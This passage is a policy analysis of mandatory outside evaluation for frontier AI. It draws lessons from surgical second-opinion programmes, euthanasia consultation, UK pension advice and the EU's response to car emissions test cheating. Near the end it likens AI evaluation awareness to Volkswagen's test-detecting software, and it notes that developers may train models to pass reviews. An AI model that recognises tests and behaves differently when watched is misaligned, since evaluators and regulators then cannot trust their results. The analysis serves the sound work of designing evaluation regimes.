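| Using a model only internally | Powerful models that stay inside the company for months | That developers would delay release to avoid evaluation |
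| Releasing elsewhere first | Companies withholding models from Europe | That an evaluation rule alone would cause this |

Staying under a compute threshold is the least worrying way for frontier developers to avoid a mandate. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could get under the American threshold by using 9% less compute, which would probably reduce the model's capability only a little, while one planning 10²⁷ would have to use 90% less. Developers therefore have the most reason to do this when their models are near the threshold, and lawmakers can move the threshold or, like Illinois, add later fine-tuning to the total. OpenAI's o1-mini is a capable model that fell below a threshold, but there is no sign that OpenAI designed it to do so.

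Updates are a bigger problem because companies release so many of them. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders renewed access. This isn't evasion now, because no law forbids it. But if a rule applied only to new models, a developer could continue the practice and call any change that was hard to classify an "update".

Internal use may be the most attractive option for developers under a mandate. If a mandatory review delays a release by 60 days, the developer loses 60 days of sales, but its own researchers can still use the model during that time. Anthropic used its unreleased Model 2 internally for at least three months when it faced no such review. A rule that applies only from release does not limit internal use and makes it slightly more appealing.

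Companies have held products back from a market because of its laws. In 2024, Meta kept its first Llama models that could process images out of the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation there. The dispute was mainly about privacy law, so the case shows only that a large developer will accept losing some European users, which costs far less than leaving the American market would.

### How to tell whether a mandate worked

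Comparing the number of evaluations before and after a law that started in January 2027 would overstate the law's effect, because outside evaluation was already expanding in late 2026, after the hacking incidents.

A better method is to compare the change among developers the law covers with the change among those it doesn't. Suppose the share of releases with an adequate outside evaluation rises from 60% to 90% in the first group and from 20% to 30% in the second. The first group gained 30 percentage points, but 10 of those might have come without the law, which leaves an estimated effect of 20 points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Checking whether they moved together in earlier years would help test that assumption.

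The main difficulty is the small number of frontier developers. With ten releases per group in each period, the 95% confidence interval for that effect would run from about −32 to 72 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with a large benefit or with serious harm. A hundred releases per group would narrow the interval to between 4 and 36 percentage points, but frontier developers won't produce that many comparable releases for years. Releases from the same company also resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals show.

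Researchers could learn more from each release by recording how many days evaluators had, what kind of access they got, and whether anyone outside the company confirmed the fixes. If a law raised the typical evaluation from four days to 20, researchers could see the effect even with a handful of developers, especially if evaluations stayed at four days for developers the law didn't cover. Evaluators that follow AEF-1 already disclose their working conditions. Researchers should start collecting this information before a mandate passes, because companies may change their behaviour as soon as they expect one.

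## Required second opinions in medicine

For now, evidence about compulsory review has to come from outside AI, and medicine has a lot of it. From the 1970s, American insurers and state governments required many patients to see a second doctor before an operation, and researchers measured how many went and how often the two doctors disagreed. Latin American hospitals later tested a similar rule in a randomised trial. The Netherlands and Belgium require a second doctor's opinion before euthanasia.

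### Few patients volunteered

Eugene McCarthy set up an early second-opinion programme in New York in 1972 for a union benefit fund, according to *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a 1992 report by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General. In 1974, McCarthy reported that 18.7% of second opinions did not confirm the first doctor's advice to operate, a share researchers call the nonconfirmation rate. The programme saved an estimated $2.63 for every dollar it cost.

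A U.S. House subcommittee estimated that surgeons had performed 2.4 million unnecessary operations in 1974 and that 11,900 people died as a result. The subcommittee wanted second opinions before non-emergency operations under Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and Medicaid, the state-run insurance for poor people.

The government first tried to persuade patients to get second opinions, an effort described in *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985), the record of a March hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging. Officials distributed more than 9 million brochures and opened a telephone hotline, which received about 1,000 inquiries a month nationwide. In trials in New York and Detroit, Medicare also waived the patient's share of the cost. The New York area had plenty of doctors for this, with about 1,900 surgeons available to give second opinions.

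Hardly anyone used the free scheme. In one year, 1,763 New York patients used it while 142,000 had surgery, a rate of 1.2%. In Michigan, 116 patients used it, compared with about 44,000 operations, a rate of 0.3%.

These figures understate patients' interest in second opinions. Officials told the committee that 20% of the New York patients whose doctors recommended elective surgery were already getting second opinions on their own, from doctors they chose. The scheme added few people to that group. Still, four in five patients went ahead on one doctor's recommendation, even when a second opinion was free.

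Richard Kusserow, the department's inspector general, said that older patients feared offending their doctors. Several senators thought a legal requirement would solve this, because a patient could then blame the law. Larry Penberthy, an engineer from Seattle, told the committee how hard it had been to defy a cardiologist who wanted to operate within ten days.

Low participation limits what any voluntary scheme can achieve. Suppose 2% of patients get a second opinion, 18.7% of those hear that they don't need the operation, and 60% of that group cancel it, the same share as in the New York programme. The number of operations then falls by about 0.2%. The department's first estimate for the Medicare trials was a fall of 0.2% to 0.3%, and a later study put it at 0.04%.

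If the same rates held with full participation, operations would fall by 11%, which made compulsion look attractive. That estimate depends on patients who are required to get a second opinion being similar to those who choose to. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) found that second doctors confirmed the first opinion much more often in mandatory programmes than in voluntary ones, presumably because people who seek a second opinion unprompted have some reason to doubt the first.

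### Massachusetts makes one opinion compulsory

In 1977, Massachusetts began requiring Medicaid patients to get a second opinion before any of eight common operations. If the second doctor disagreed with the first, the patient had to see a third before Medicaid would pay. The patient could then have the operation at public expense even if both outside doctors had advised against it.

In the first year in Boston, about 1,590 of 2,060 patients (77.2%) took part. Second doctors advised about 180 of them (11.3%) against surgery. Of those, 82 saw a third doctor, who sided with the surgeon in 57 cases.

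The third doctors objected in 25 of 82 cases (30%), nearly three times the rate at which second doctors had objected to patients in general. That the third doctors usually disagreed with the second doesn't necessarily mean the second doctors were wrong, because the third doctors could be wrong too. The third doctors' objection rate would have been about the same as the second doctors' if objections were pure chance, and close to 100% if every objection reflected a problem that any competent doctor would see. The actual rate was closer to chance, with a correlation of about 0.2 between the two outside doctors' objections, by the formula used earlier for AI evaluators. This figure is rough because the 82 patients still wanted their operations and the third doctors may have known what the others had said.

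A single objection was therefore a reason to reconsider the operation, but fairly weak evidence that it was unnecessary. Norman Harberger, whose company required second opinions for its employees, similarly told the senators that a disagreement shows the right treatment is debatable and gives the patient more information to choose with.

Agreement between doctors can also mislead. Penberthy consulted six doctors, and by his account five of them missed the well-developed natural detours around his blocked arteries. He warned that a second doctor may follow the same "surgical fad" as the first or be the first doctor's working partner. Committee staff reported that surgeons in one part of Vermont performed hysterectomies 300% more often than surgeons in another. A patient in the first area who asked a second local doctor would probably have received advice based on the same local custom.

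### How large the sentinel effect was

Massachusetts seemed to get impressive results. One independent study estimated that operations covered by the rule fell by 20% and that Medicaid saved $3 to $4 for every dollar spent on the programme. Another, by the research firm Abt Associates, found that operations fell by 15% to 30% in five areas of the state.

Very little of the fall in surgery under required second opinions came from patients changing their minds. An evaluation that federal officials described to the Senate Special Committee on Aging found that operations had fallen by 23.8%. In that evaluation, 3% of patients decided against surgery after a negative opinion, and another 1.3%, who would otherwise have declined surgery, decided to have it. The net direct effect was a reduction of 1.7%.

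The evaluators attributed the other 22.1 percentage points, more than 90% of the fall, to the sentinel effect, in which surgeons proposed fewer doubtful operations because they knew a colleague would review each one. If they are right, the effect also explains why voluntary schemes achieved so little, since a surgeon whose patients almost never ask for a second opinion has no reason to expect one.

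Nobody measured the sentinel effect directly. The evaluators took the total drop in operations, subtracted the part they could explain, and called the remainder the sentinel effect. That remainder would also include anything else that reduced operations in those years. For example, some patients may have given up on surgery because of the extra appointment, or some surgeons may have stopped taking Medicaid cases.

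The Institute of Medicine warned that comparisons before and after a review programme can overstate its effect, because hospital use was already levelling off and then falling in the late 1970s. But elective operations rose by 24% nationally between 1971 and 1978, so for surgery the background trend may have hidden part of the programme's effect instead of inflating it. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the research on second-opinion programmes and found that every study lacked a proper control group, a full measure of costs and outcomes, or enough time and scale. They concluded that the programmes' value was still an open question. A sentinel effect in Massachusetts seems likely to me, but I have little trust in a figure as precise as 22 percentage points.

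We also know little about how the missing operations would have affected patients. Abt found no appreciable effect on health among patients who changed their decision after a second opinion, which suggests that skipping surgery did them no harm. But the study did not cover people whose doctors, because of the rule, never recommended an operation. According to the evaluators' explanation, those people account for nearly all of the reduction in surgery.

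### Seeing the patient or reading the file

Kusserow had recommended a national mandate in 1983. The Health Care Financing Administration, which oversaw Medicare and Medicaid, opposed it. Its acting deputy administrator, James Scott, told the senators that newly created peer review organisations would produce the same sentinel effect. These organisations were groups of doctors who checked whether hospital treatment was necessary, sometimes before it was given and sometimes after.

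Kusserow replied that these reviewers read the file without examining the patient, so they saw only what the first doctor had written. They also didn't cover operations outside hospitals, which were becoming more common, and the procedures they checked varied from place to place. A reviewer who only reads the file can still make a surgeon more careful, but will struggle to find errors in the file. There is a similar dispute over whether to audit an AI developer's documents or test its model.

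John Heinz, who chaired the committee, asked whether the agency had any experiment comparing the two methods. Scott said none was planned. By then the government had spent about $2.5 million and seven years studying second opinions, but it still could not say whether they added anything to a review of the paperwork.

### What a low rate of disagreement means

Fourteen states required second opinions under Medicaid by 1990. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a companion to the 1992 evaluation, compared their rules. Medicaid paid for the operation regardless of the second opinion in nine states, while a negative opinion stopped payment in the other five.

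Eight states supplied nonconfirmation rates, which averaged 4.9%, far below McCarthy's 18.7%, and ranged from 0.59% in Oregon to 10.6% in Michigan. The three lowest rates were in Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota, the only states of the eight where a negative opinion stopped payment. The other five states were Michigan, Washington, Wisconsin, Massachusetts and New Jersey. If the payment rule were unrelated to the rates, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that the three states that stopped payment had the three lowest rates.

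Consultants may have been less willing to object when an objection would prevent the operation. A doctor who is 60% sure that surgery is unnecessary might say so if the patient can ignore the advice, but approve the surgery if objecting would block it.

Surgeons may instead have been more careful where a negative opinion stopped payment, since they had more reason to propose only operations that a colleague would approve. The consultants would then have had less to object to.

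The operations each state covered could also explain much of the pattern, because a short list of disputed operations will produce more disagreement than a long list of routine ones, whatever the payment rule. Oregon required a second opinion for every elective hospital operation, including many that no doctor would question, and Colorado covered 27 procedures. Washington, with the second-highest rate, covered only two. States usually chose operations that were common and expensive, and some also looked for ones that doctors often disagreed about.

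The consultants' independence explains less of the difference in nonconfirmation rates. Michigan, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Colorado had the strictest rules, which included choosing consultants from an approved panel and forbidding them to perform the operation. Michigan had the highest nonconfirmation rate of the eight states, but Colorado had the second-lowest.

These explanations have very different implications. Suppose, for example, that surgeons would normally propose 1,000 operations, of which 100 are unnecessary, and that patients always follow the second doctor's advice.

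| What happens | Operations proposed | Unnecessary ones among them | Objections | Nonconfirmation rate | Unnecessary operations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants catch half of the unnecessary operations | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5% | 50 |
| Surgeons drop 80 unnecessary operations in advance, and consultants catch half of the rest | 920 | 20 | 10 | 1.1% | 90 |
| Consultants object only to the clearest tenth | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1% | 10 |

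The best and worst of these programmes can both have a rate of about 1%. Telling them apart requires knowing how many operations surgeons proposed before and after the rule began, preferably with similar figures from a state without such a rule. The inspectors didn't have that information for most states.

In Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington, about half of the patients who received a negative opinion had the operation anyway. The other half apparently didn't, so the advice may have been useful. The patients who went ahead weren't necessarily mistaken, since the third doctors in Boston had often sided with the surgeon.

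### Why Michigan stopped and the inspectors changed their minds

An early state study of Michigan's programme found that the seven operations the programme covered were performed about 35% less often, saving $3.7 million a year. The state nevertheless ended the programme in October 1990.

Michigan officials gave the HHS Office of Inspector General several reasons for merging the second-opinion programme with the state's separate review of hospital admissions. Half of the patients who received a negative opinion had surgery anyway, and the admissions review had found about 3% of the operations it examined to be medically unnecessary. They expected a merged programme to cost less, confuse doctors and patients less, and let the state keep the medical criteria up to date instead of relying on each consultant's knowledge. Officials also believed that doctors had grown used to review and changed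 their habits, so the second-opinion requirement, which had made sense when the programme began, was no longer needed.

The last reason is hard to assess. Michigan could safely stop requiring second opinions if surgeons had permanently learned to avoid doubtful operations, but the old habits might return if they had been careful only because a colleague was going to check. A rise in operations after 1990 would have suggested the latter, but the inspectors collected their information too early to see one. Michigan did keep another form of review, so its surgeons never went entirely unchecked.

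Elsewhere the evidence was mixed. Colorado found its programme worthwhile. Wisconsin's evaluators reported clear savings in 1981 but found in 1985 that the programme only broke even. Their latest study examined two operations and found that the savings justified the cost for only one. Private insurers told the inspectors that the large early savings were no longer possible because second doctors now usually agreed with the first.

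The inspectors had once estimated that national mandates would save $157 million a year, and the federal government had proposed a rule for Medicaid in 1986. In 1992 the inspectors supported dropping the rule, though they did not conclude that second opinions had failed. Eleven of the 14 states with programmes had not evaluated them in the previous two years, and the few results conflicted. Most other states were using some form of advance approval instead. The proposed rule would have excused any state whose own system worked as well as second opinions, but nobody could apply that test without knowing how well second opinions worked.

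Employers and insurers told the Institute of Medicine that they increasingly thought it wasteful to send every patient to a second doctor without first screening out the obvious cases. The EU's Code of Practice for AI does similar screening by exempting models that are no riskier than ones already judged acceptable.

Medicare still lets patients choose whether to get a second opinion. Its page on *Second surgical opinions* says that patients who have met their annual deductible pay 20% of the approved cost, and that Medicare also covers a third opinion if the first two differ.

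### A randomised trial of caesarean sections

*Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial with a control group, which the American studies lacked. The researchers put 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico into matched pairs and randomly chose one hospital in each pair to require second opinions. Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, with a total of 149,276 deliveries.

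For six months, any doctor in the selected hospitals who decided on a non-emergency caesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher standing. The two discussed the case using written guidelines, and the first doctor then made the final decision. London reports in *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* that doctors complied in 88% of cases.

The caesarean rate fell by 1.9 percentage points relative to the control hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.8), according to Chapman, Nagle and colleagues (2019), in *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*. This is a relative fall of about 7%, whereas Althabe and colleagues had hoped for 25%. The rate of unplanned caesareans fell by 2.2 points, and the rate of planned ones did not change.

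The trial also provides better evidence on the sentinel effect. The consultants agreed with the first doctor 96% of the time, and the consultation changed the decision in only 2% of cases. Caesareans made up about 26% of births in these hospitals before the rule, so changing 2% of the decisions would lower the rate by only about half a percentage point. The remaining 1.4 points of the decline seem to come from doctors proposing fewer caesareans because they would have to defend each one.

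However, half a percentage point lies within the confidence interval, so the consultations alone could account for the whole effect. The trial makes a sentinel effect more believable but doesn't establish its size. It also suggests that the 20% fall in Massachusetts either had other causes as well or was specific to that programme. American surgeons, for example, faced an outside consultant and a possible third opinion, while the Latin American doctors talked to a colleague and then decided for themselves.

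It is unclear why planned caesareans didn't fall. Once a doctor has booked an operation and the family has arranged to be there, changing the plan is presumably harder than during labour, when the decision is still open. An AI evaluator who arrives after the developer has announced a launch date may face the same problem.

The rule had no measurable effect on deaths of mothers or babies, or on admissions to intensive care. Maternal deaths are so rare that even this trial could have missed a small change. Mothers were equally satisfied in both groups. Of the doctors who had worked under the rule, 87% thought it feasible in public hospitals but only 41% thought it feasible in private ones. Chapman and colleagues found no other eligible trial of such a policy and called for more trials.

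### One independent doctor before euthanasia

In the Netherlands and Belgium, a doctor must consult a second, independent doctor before ending a patient's life at the patient's request, a decision that can't be reversed. Under the Belgian law of 2002, the consultant reads the medical file, examines the patient, and checks that the suffering is unbearable and the request voluntary. If the patient isn't expected to die soon, the law also requires a third doctor, either a psychiatrist or a specialist in the disease. The first doctor must report the case to a national commission afterwards.

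*Nationwide survey to evaluate the decision-making process in euthanasia requests in Belgium* (Cohen, Van Wesemael and colleagues, 2014) uses 2009 survey answers from 244 Dutch-speaking doctors who had received a euthanasia request. These doctors had consulted a colleague in 70% of the most recent requests and in 92% of the cases that ended in euthanasia. Some of those who didn't consult had already decided to refuse, so 92% is the better measure of compliance. An earlier study in the Netherlands found 97%, before euthanasia became fully legal there. Only 34% of the Belgian doctors surveyed replied, and those who had broken the law may have been less willing to do so.

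Lack of independence was a bigger problem than lack of participation. Only 42% of the Belgian consultants were not colleagues of the first doctor. Consultants trained for this work by LEIF, a voluntary organisation, were more independent than the rest.

| The consultant | Trained by LEIF | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Was not a colleague of the first doctor | 68.6% | 30.3% |
| Was not also treating the patient | 88.7% | 53.8% |
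| Did not already know the patient | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Talked to or examined the patient | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrote a report | 72.9% | 67.0% |
| Concluded that the legal conditions were met | 90.2% | 76.3% |

The trained doctors objected less often, even though they were more independent. First doctors may have brought them clearer cases, or doctors who volunteer for this training may be more sympathetic to euthanasia. The trained consultants also helped perform the euthanasia more often, in 44% of cases compared with 24% for the others. A consultant can have no ties to the first doctor and still have views that make one answer more likely. The same is true of AI evaluators, who may admire or fear the technology.

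After the patient's death, five regional committees in the Netherlands and the national commission in Belgium review the cases that doctors report. *Reporting of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide in the Netherlands* (Buiting, van Delden and colleagues, 2009) examines how the Dutch reviews worked in 2005. The committees received 1,933 reports and asked for more information about 115 of them, or 6%. Consultation was the most common subject of the queries the study examined, coming up in 41% of them. The consultant's independence came up in 19%.

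The committees therefore questioned independence in only about 1% of all reported cases. Yet 24% of the doctors' reports in the sample did not make clear how the doctor and the consultant knew each other. The consultant's report may have explained this in many of these cases. If it did not, the committees left many unclear relationships unquestioned.

A review after death can't help the patient, but it can show whether doctors follow the rules and can influence how they handle the next case. It covers only the cases that doctors report. Cohen and colleagues note that Belgium had almost twice as many euthanasia cases in 2007 as doctors reported, though doctors often didn't regard the unreported ones as euthanasia. AI incident reporting involves similar uncertainty about what counts as a reportable case.

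### What carries over to frontier AI

The best argument for requiring second opinions in medicine was that hardly anyone sought them voluntarily, but the leading American AI developers already volunteer for independent evaluation. A requirement could still make evaluators less afraid of offending developers, much as the senators hoped it would make patients less afraid of offending their doctors.

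In medicine, the nonconfirmation rate was lower when second opinions were mandatory, probably because patients who sought them voluntarily had the more doubtful operations and compulsion brought in more routine cases. A mandate for AI evaluations might also change the results, but in the opposite direction. The developers most open to outsiders tend to have better safety grades, so a law that brought in the others could produce more unfavourable evaluations, even if no model became more dangerous.

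The caesarean trial suggests that any sentinel effect on AI developers will be modest when the reviewer has no veto. But a developer that abandons a finished model loses everything it spent on training, which is far more than a surgeon loses by not proposing one operation. Developers therefore have more reason to prepare for the review, and also more reason to train the model to pass it. Surgeons had less scope for this because they couldn't change a patient's condition to win the reviewer's approval.

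Officials should be careful about judging an AI evaluator by its number of unfavourable evaluations. If it approved 99 models out of 100, critics would call it a rubber stamp, and supporters would say that developers had become careful. As with the American states, the approval rate alone wouldn't show who was right. It would help to know how many launches developers delayed or changed before the evaluator saw the model, and a law could require developers to record this.

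Medicine also shows that a law requiring independent second opinions needs measures to make them independent. American states specified approved panels and banned consultants from performing the operation. Belgium required independence but didn't provide trained consultants, and most doctors turned to a colleague.

The reasons for making a required second opinion non-binding in medicine don't apply well to frontier AI. A patient who hears two conflicting opinions bears most of the consequences of choosing between them, so it makes sense to let the patient decide. When an evaluator and a developer disagree about a model, the people at risk are mostly outsiders who have no say. This supports giving someone other than the developer the power to stop a release, though it doesn't settle who that should be.

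Most of these schemes also differed from AI evaluation in the kind of error they were meant to catch. Outside euthanasia, they were meant to prevent overuse, such as an operation that would not help the patient. The second doctor could examine the same patient and judge whether the expected benefit justified the risk. An AI evaluator mainly looks for dangers that the developer has missed or played down. Missing such a danger could harm millions of people, whereas a mistaken second opinion usually harmed one patient.

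Medical researchers also had enough cases to measure the effect of a required second opinion. A trial needed 34 hospitals and nearly 150,000 births to detect a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the caesarean rate, and the result was only just statistically significant. Frontier developers release far too few models for a trial like that, so research on an AI mandate could more realistically follow the Belgian and Dutch studies of how doctors carried out consultations.

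Above all, the second doctor judged one decision about one patient, and the opinion only had to remain valid until the operation. Removing a gall bladder is final, and so is publishing a model's weights. But a developer can give a hosted model new tools or change the model itself after release. Hosting is therefore more like a long-term prescription, which a doctor reviews from time to time because the patient's condition changes and other doctors add new drugs.

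## One required outside check in pension transfers, car approval and drug approval

The strictest American programmes for second opinions on surgery barred the consulting doctor from performing the operation, so that doctor gained nothing by recommending it. The United Kingdom made independent advice compulsory for people giving up a guaranteed pension, but did not stop advisers from making their fee depend on the client going ahead. In European car approval, a car's software could recognise the laboratory test. In American drug approval, clinical trials were too small and short to reveal rare or slow side effects.

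### Pension advisers with a stake in the transfer

A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. A member can exchange it for a pot of money in a defined contribution pension, which is more flexible but doesn't guarantee an income. The member can't reverse the exchange. Before it goes ahead, section 48 of the *Pension Schemes Act 2015* requires the scheme's trustees to check that the member has received independent advice, unless the pension is worth £30,000 or less.

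The Pensions Regulator's *DB to DC transfers and conversions* (2015) tells trustees to confirm that an authorised adviser gave the advice, but not to ask what the adviser recommended or whether the member is following it. A member can therefore transfer against the adviser's recommendation.

Few people transferred their pensions against advice. According to *Pension transfer advice* (2020), a policy paper from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates advisers, nearly 235,000 people took advice between April 2015 and September 2018, and advisers told 69% of them to transfer. Of the about 73,000 people advised not to, a little over 9,500 (13%) transferred anyway. By contrast, in three American states, about half of the patients who received a negative second opinion still had the operation. Some of the pension savers would have kept their pensions even without advice, but a negative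 recommendation seems to have had a real effect. Advisers gave too few of them, however, since the FCA thinks most people should keep a guaranteed pension.

The worst results came from the British Steel scheme. Its sponsor, Tata Steel UK, separated from the scheme in 2017, and some 44,000 members had until February 2018 to submit their papers if they wanted to transfer out. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) found that 7,834 members transferred pensions worth £2.8 billion, about 95% of them after taking advice from a regulated firm. When FCA staff reviewed advisers' files, they found that 47% of the advice was unsuitable and only about a fifth was clearly suitable. They couldn't tell for the other 32%. Across the whole transfer market, 17% of advice was unsuitable.

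Most of the advisers were paid only if the client transferred, an arrangement called contingent charging. The FCA says a fee of nearly £10,000 was not unusual for a transfer of average size, so an adviser who recommended staying could lose that much. About 79% of the British Steel members who took advice transferred. On these figures, roughly 2,000 took advice and stayed.

But the fee alone can't explain why the advice at British Steel was nearly three times as likely to be unsuitable, because contingent charging was usual throughout the market. The members also distrusted their employer and had little time, and local firms with limited experience of such transfers suddenly had many clients. In October 2018, according to Professional Adviser, the FCA said the evidence did not show that contingent charging was the main cause of poor outcomes.

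The regulator, the FCA, was also badly placed to notice the problem. Only five of the estimated 369 firms that advised British Steel members were large enough for regular contact with it. The trustees knew how many members were asking about transfers, but the FCA didn't. In December 2017 the trustees sent a joint warning to about 12,000 members who had requested a quotation. By January only 2,054 transfers had gone through, so nearly three-quarters of the eventual total came later, despite the warning.

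### Changing how advisers charge

Since October 2020, advisers have had to charge the same amount whether they recommend transferring or staying. The FCA made exceptions for some people who are more likely to benefit from a transfer and can't afford to pay for advice up front. It also introduced cheaper "abridged" advice, in which the adviser can only recommend staying or say that the answer is unclear and offer full advice.

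The same idea could apply to AI evaluation. An evaluator with only a few days can find a serious danger but can't establish that there is none. A law could let a short evaluation trigger a longer one but not clear a model for release.

We know little about whether the charging ban improved the advice. Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) evaluated the ban for the FCA in *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*. The table uses their figures, and the last column divides transfers by people advised.

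| Financial year | People advised | Transfers | Transfers as a share of people advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 58,956 | 32,452 | 55% |
| 2020–21 | 40,701 | 25,126 | 62% |
| 2021–22 | 36,216 | 22,434 | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 23,549 | 13,765 | 58% |
| 2023–24 | 9,239 | 3,981 | 43% |

Transfers fell by 31% between 2019–20 and 2021–22. The much larger fall after that probably came from rising interest rates, which reduced the sums that schemes offered. The share of advised people who transferred rose at first, but this may not count against the ban. Once people had to pay for advice whether or not they transferred, those who were unsure may have stopped asking for it, and abridged advice may have diverted others who would have been advised against transferring.

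Bridger and colleagues also compared firms that had used contingent charging with firms that hadn't. They estimated that the ban drove about 129 firms out of the market in the year after its announcement, though one version of the analysis found no statistically significant effect. Insurance costs rose steeply over the same period and probably drove out some firms too. Bridger and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining firms gave more suitable advice, because the FCA thought collecting the files would burden firms too much.

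This seems like a mistake. If reviewers checked 100 random files and found 47 unsuitable, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 57%, which is easily narrow enough to distinguish British Steel from the rest of the market. Anyone who sets up mandatory AI evaluations should pay for somebody to repeat a few of them properly.

### Who paid for the bad advice

The FCA first encouraged British Steel pension scheme members to complain, but by March 2022 only a quarter of those who had taken advice had complained. It then made firms review their own cases, using its tools and under its supervision. The firms judged 49% of their advice unsuitable, close to the FCA's latest estimate of 46%. Firms can apparently assess themselves fairly honestly when a regulator sets the method and checks the results, although some of the worst advisers had gone out of business before the review.

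At least 1,870 former members have received offers worth more than £100 million in total. But in 70% of the cases of unsuitable advice that the scheme covered, the member was due nothing, because guaranteed incomes had become cheaper to buy and the member was no worse off. An AI evaluator could similarly approve a dangerous model and be lucky that nobody misused it, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that an evaluation was good.

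Many advisers couldn't pay what they owed. By March 2022 the industry's compensation fund had upheld claims for losses of £55.3 million, but caps on individual payments left members £18 million short. A small AI evaluator would be even less able to pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits against evaluators can't replace checking their work.

In March 2026 the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints about the FCA, concluded that the regulator had known about the risks of contingent charging long before 2017 and had acted too late. The FCA rejects this, saying that the British Steel case was unique and that the regulator acted promptly once it had enough information. It also says it now shares intelligence much more closely with the other pension bodies.

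The conflict of interest was cruder than anything common in AI evaluation, and Illinois will forbid making auditors' pay depend on the result. The sudden rush for advice is the more worrying parallel. Few organisations have experience with outside evaluations, so a law that required them from a fixed date could send a lot of work to organisations that had never done it.

The clients differ too. Steelworkers wanted good pension advice but couldn't judge its quality, whereas frontier developers can judge an evaluation very well, but other people would bear much of the harm from a bad one.

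### Cars that recognised the laboratory test

Before selling a new car model in the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority. For many years, the required emissions test took place entirely in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. The Euro 6 standard limits a diesel car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to health, to 80 milligrams per kilometre.

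Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and made the pollution controls work properly only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions in a project coordinated by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. US regulators formally accused Volkswagen on September 18, 2015, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

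The problem with European diesels went beyond Volkswagen's cheating. Engineers who know every detail of a test can tune a car to pass it without software that detects the test. TU Dresden (2025) notes that NOx emissions from new generations of diesel cars rose for a long time while legal limits tightened. The TRUE Initiative's *Determination of real-world emissions from passenger vehicles using remote sensing data* (2018) describes a large and growing gap between emissions in approval tests and in normal driving.

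| Vehicle or limit | NOx, milligrams per kilometre |
|---|---|
| Laboratory limit for Euro 6 diesel cars | 80 |
| Euro 6 diesel cars on the road, about 2016 | About 500 |
| Trucks and buses under the equivalent standard | About 210 |
| Road limit for new car models from September 2017 | 168 |
| Road limit planned in 2016 for January 2020 | 120 |

The typical new diesel car thus emitted about six times the laboratory limit, and more than twice as much as a truck. Just Auto reports that the ICCT attributed the difference between cars and trucks mainly to the rules. CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017) explains that trucks had to pass an extra test outside the standard cycle before approval, and then road tests with portable instruments once they were in service. The comparison suggests that road testing helps but doesn't prove it, because it used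 only 24 trucks and buses, some of them tested on rollers, and trucks have more room for exhaust treatment.

### Better tests before sale and checks afterwards

The EU began requiring road tests in January 2016, at first only to collect data. A tester attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives on public roads, where traffic and weather vary. Binding limits took effect in September 2017 and allowed new models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. That multiple was due to fall to 1.5 by January 2020 (ICCT, 2016).

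Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, added checks on cars already on the market. National authorities must test a sample of them, and the European Commission can run its own tests and fine manufacturers.

Emissions did fall. Roadside instruments can measure the exhaust of passing cars, and a car has no obvious way to detect them. Using measurements from across Europe between 2013 and 2023, TU Dresden concluded that the road tests finally brought diesel NOx into line with requirements. Roadside measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow showed that emissions fell by an average of 60% under the new rules, although most of the newer diesels still exceeded the limit. The two findings may be compatible, because the road tests allow more NOx than the laboratory limit and a car can exceed the limit at one moment without failing over a whole trip.

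The reform did much less to reduce emissions from cars that people already owned. In the Scottish measurements, diesels approved before the road tests still emitted four to eight times their limits, even after manufacturers had updated the software. A later reform would do even less about model weights that are already published, because developers can't recall or update the copies people have downloaded.

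Recent checks on newer cars have found few violations. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found none in its standard laboratory and road tests in 2023. The Swedish Transport Agency reports that 77 of the 79 cars it tested in 2025 passed. If those cars were a random sample, the true failure rate could be from about 0.3% to 9%. No third party ran tests in the Swedish programme that year.

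As with the American second opinions, few failures could mean either good behaviour or a weak check. The roadside measurements help distinguish the two because they show independently that the cars became cleaner. Medical officials mostly had no such second source.

The timing suggests that most of the improvement came from a better test before sale. The cleaner cars were those that had to pass a road test to gain approval, and the first of them came three years before Regulation 2018/858 applied. Manufacturers may have behaved better partly because they expected the later checks. But measurements of cars already on the road showed how bad the laboratory test was, so Europe needed evidence from after sale to know what to fix in the test before sale.

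A more realistic test reduces pollution only if the rules then require someone to fix the problem it measures. The EU also replaced its laboratory test cycle for carbon dioxide, and Fuels and Lubes' *Europe falling short on curbing car emissions, auditors warn* reports that the new tests reflect reality better but haven't cut emissions from conventional cars.

Evaluation awareness in AI models resembles the code Volkswagen's engineers wrote to recognise the test. Investigators could look for that code, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code to find.

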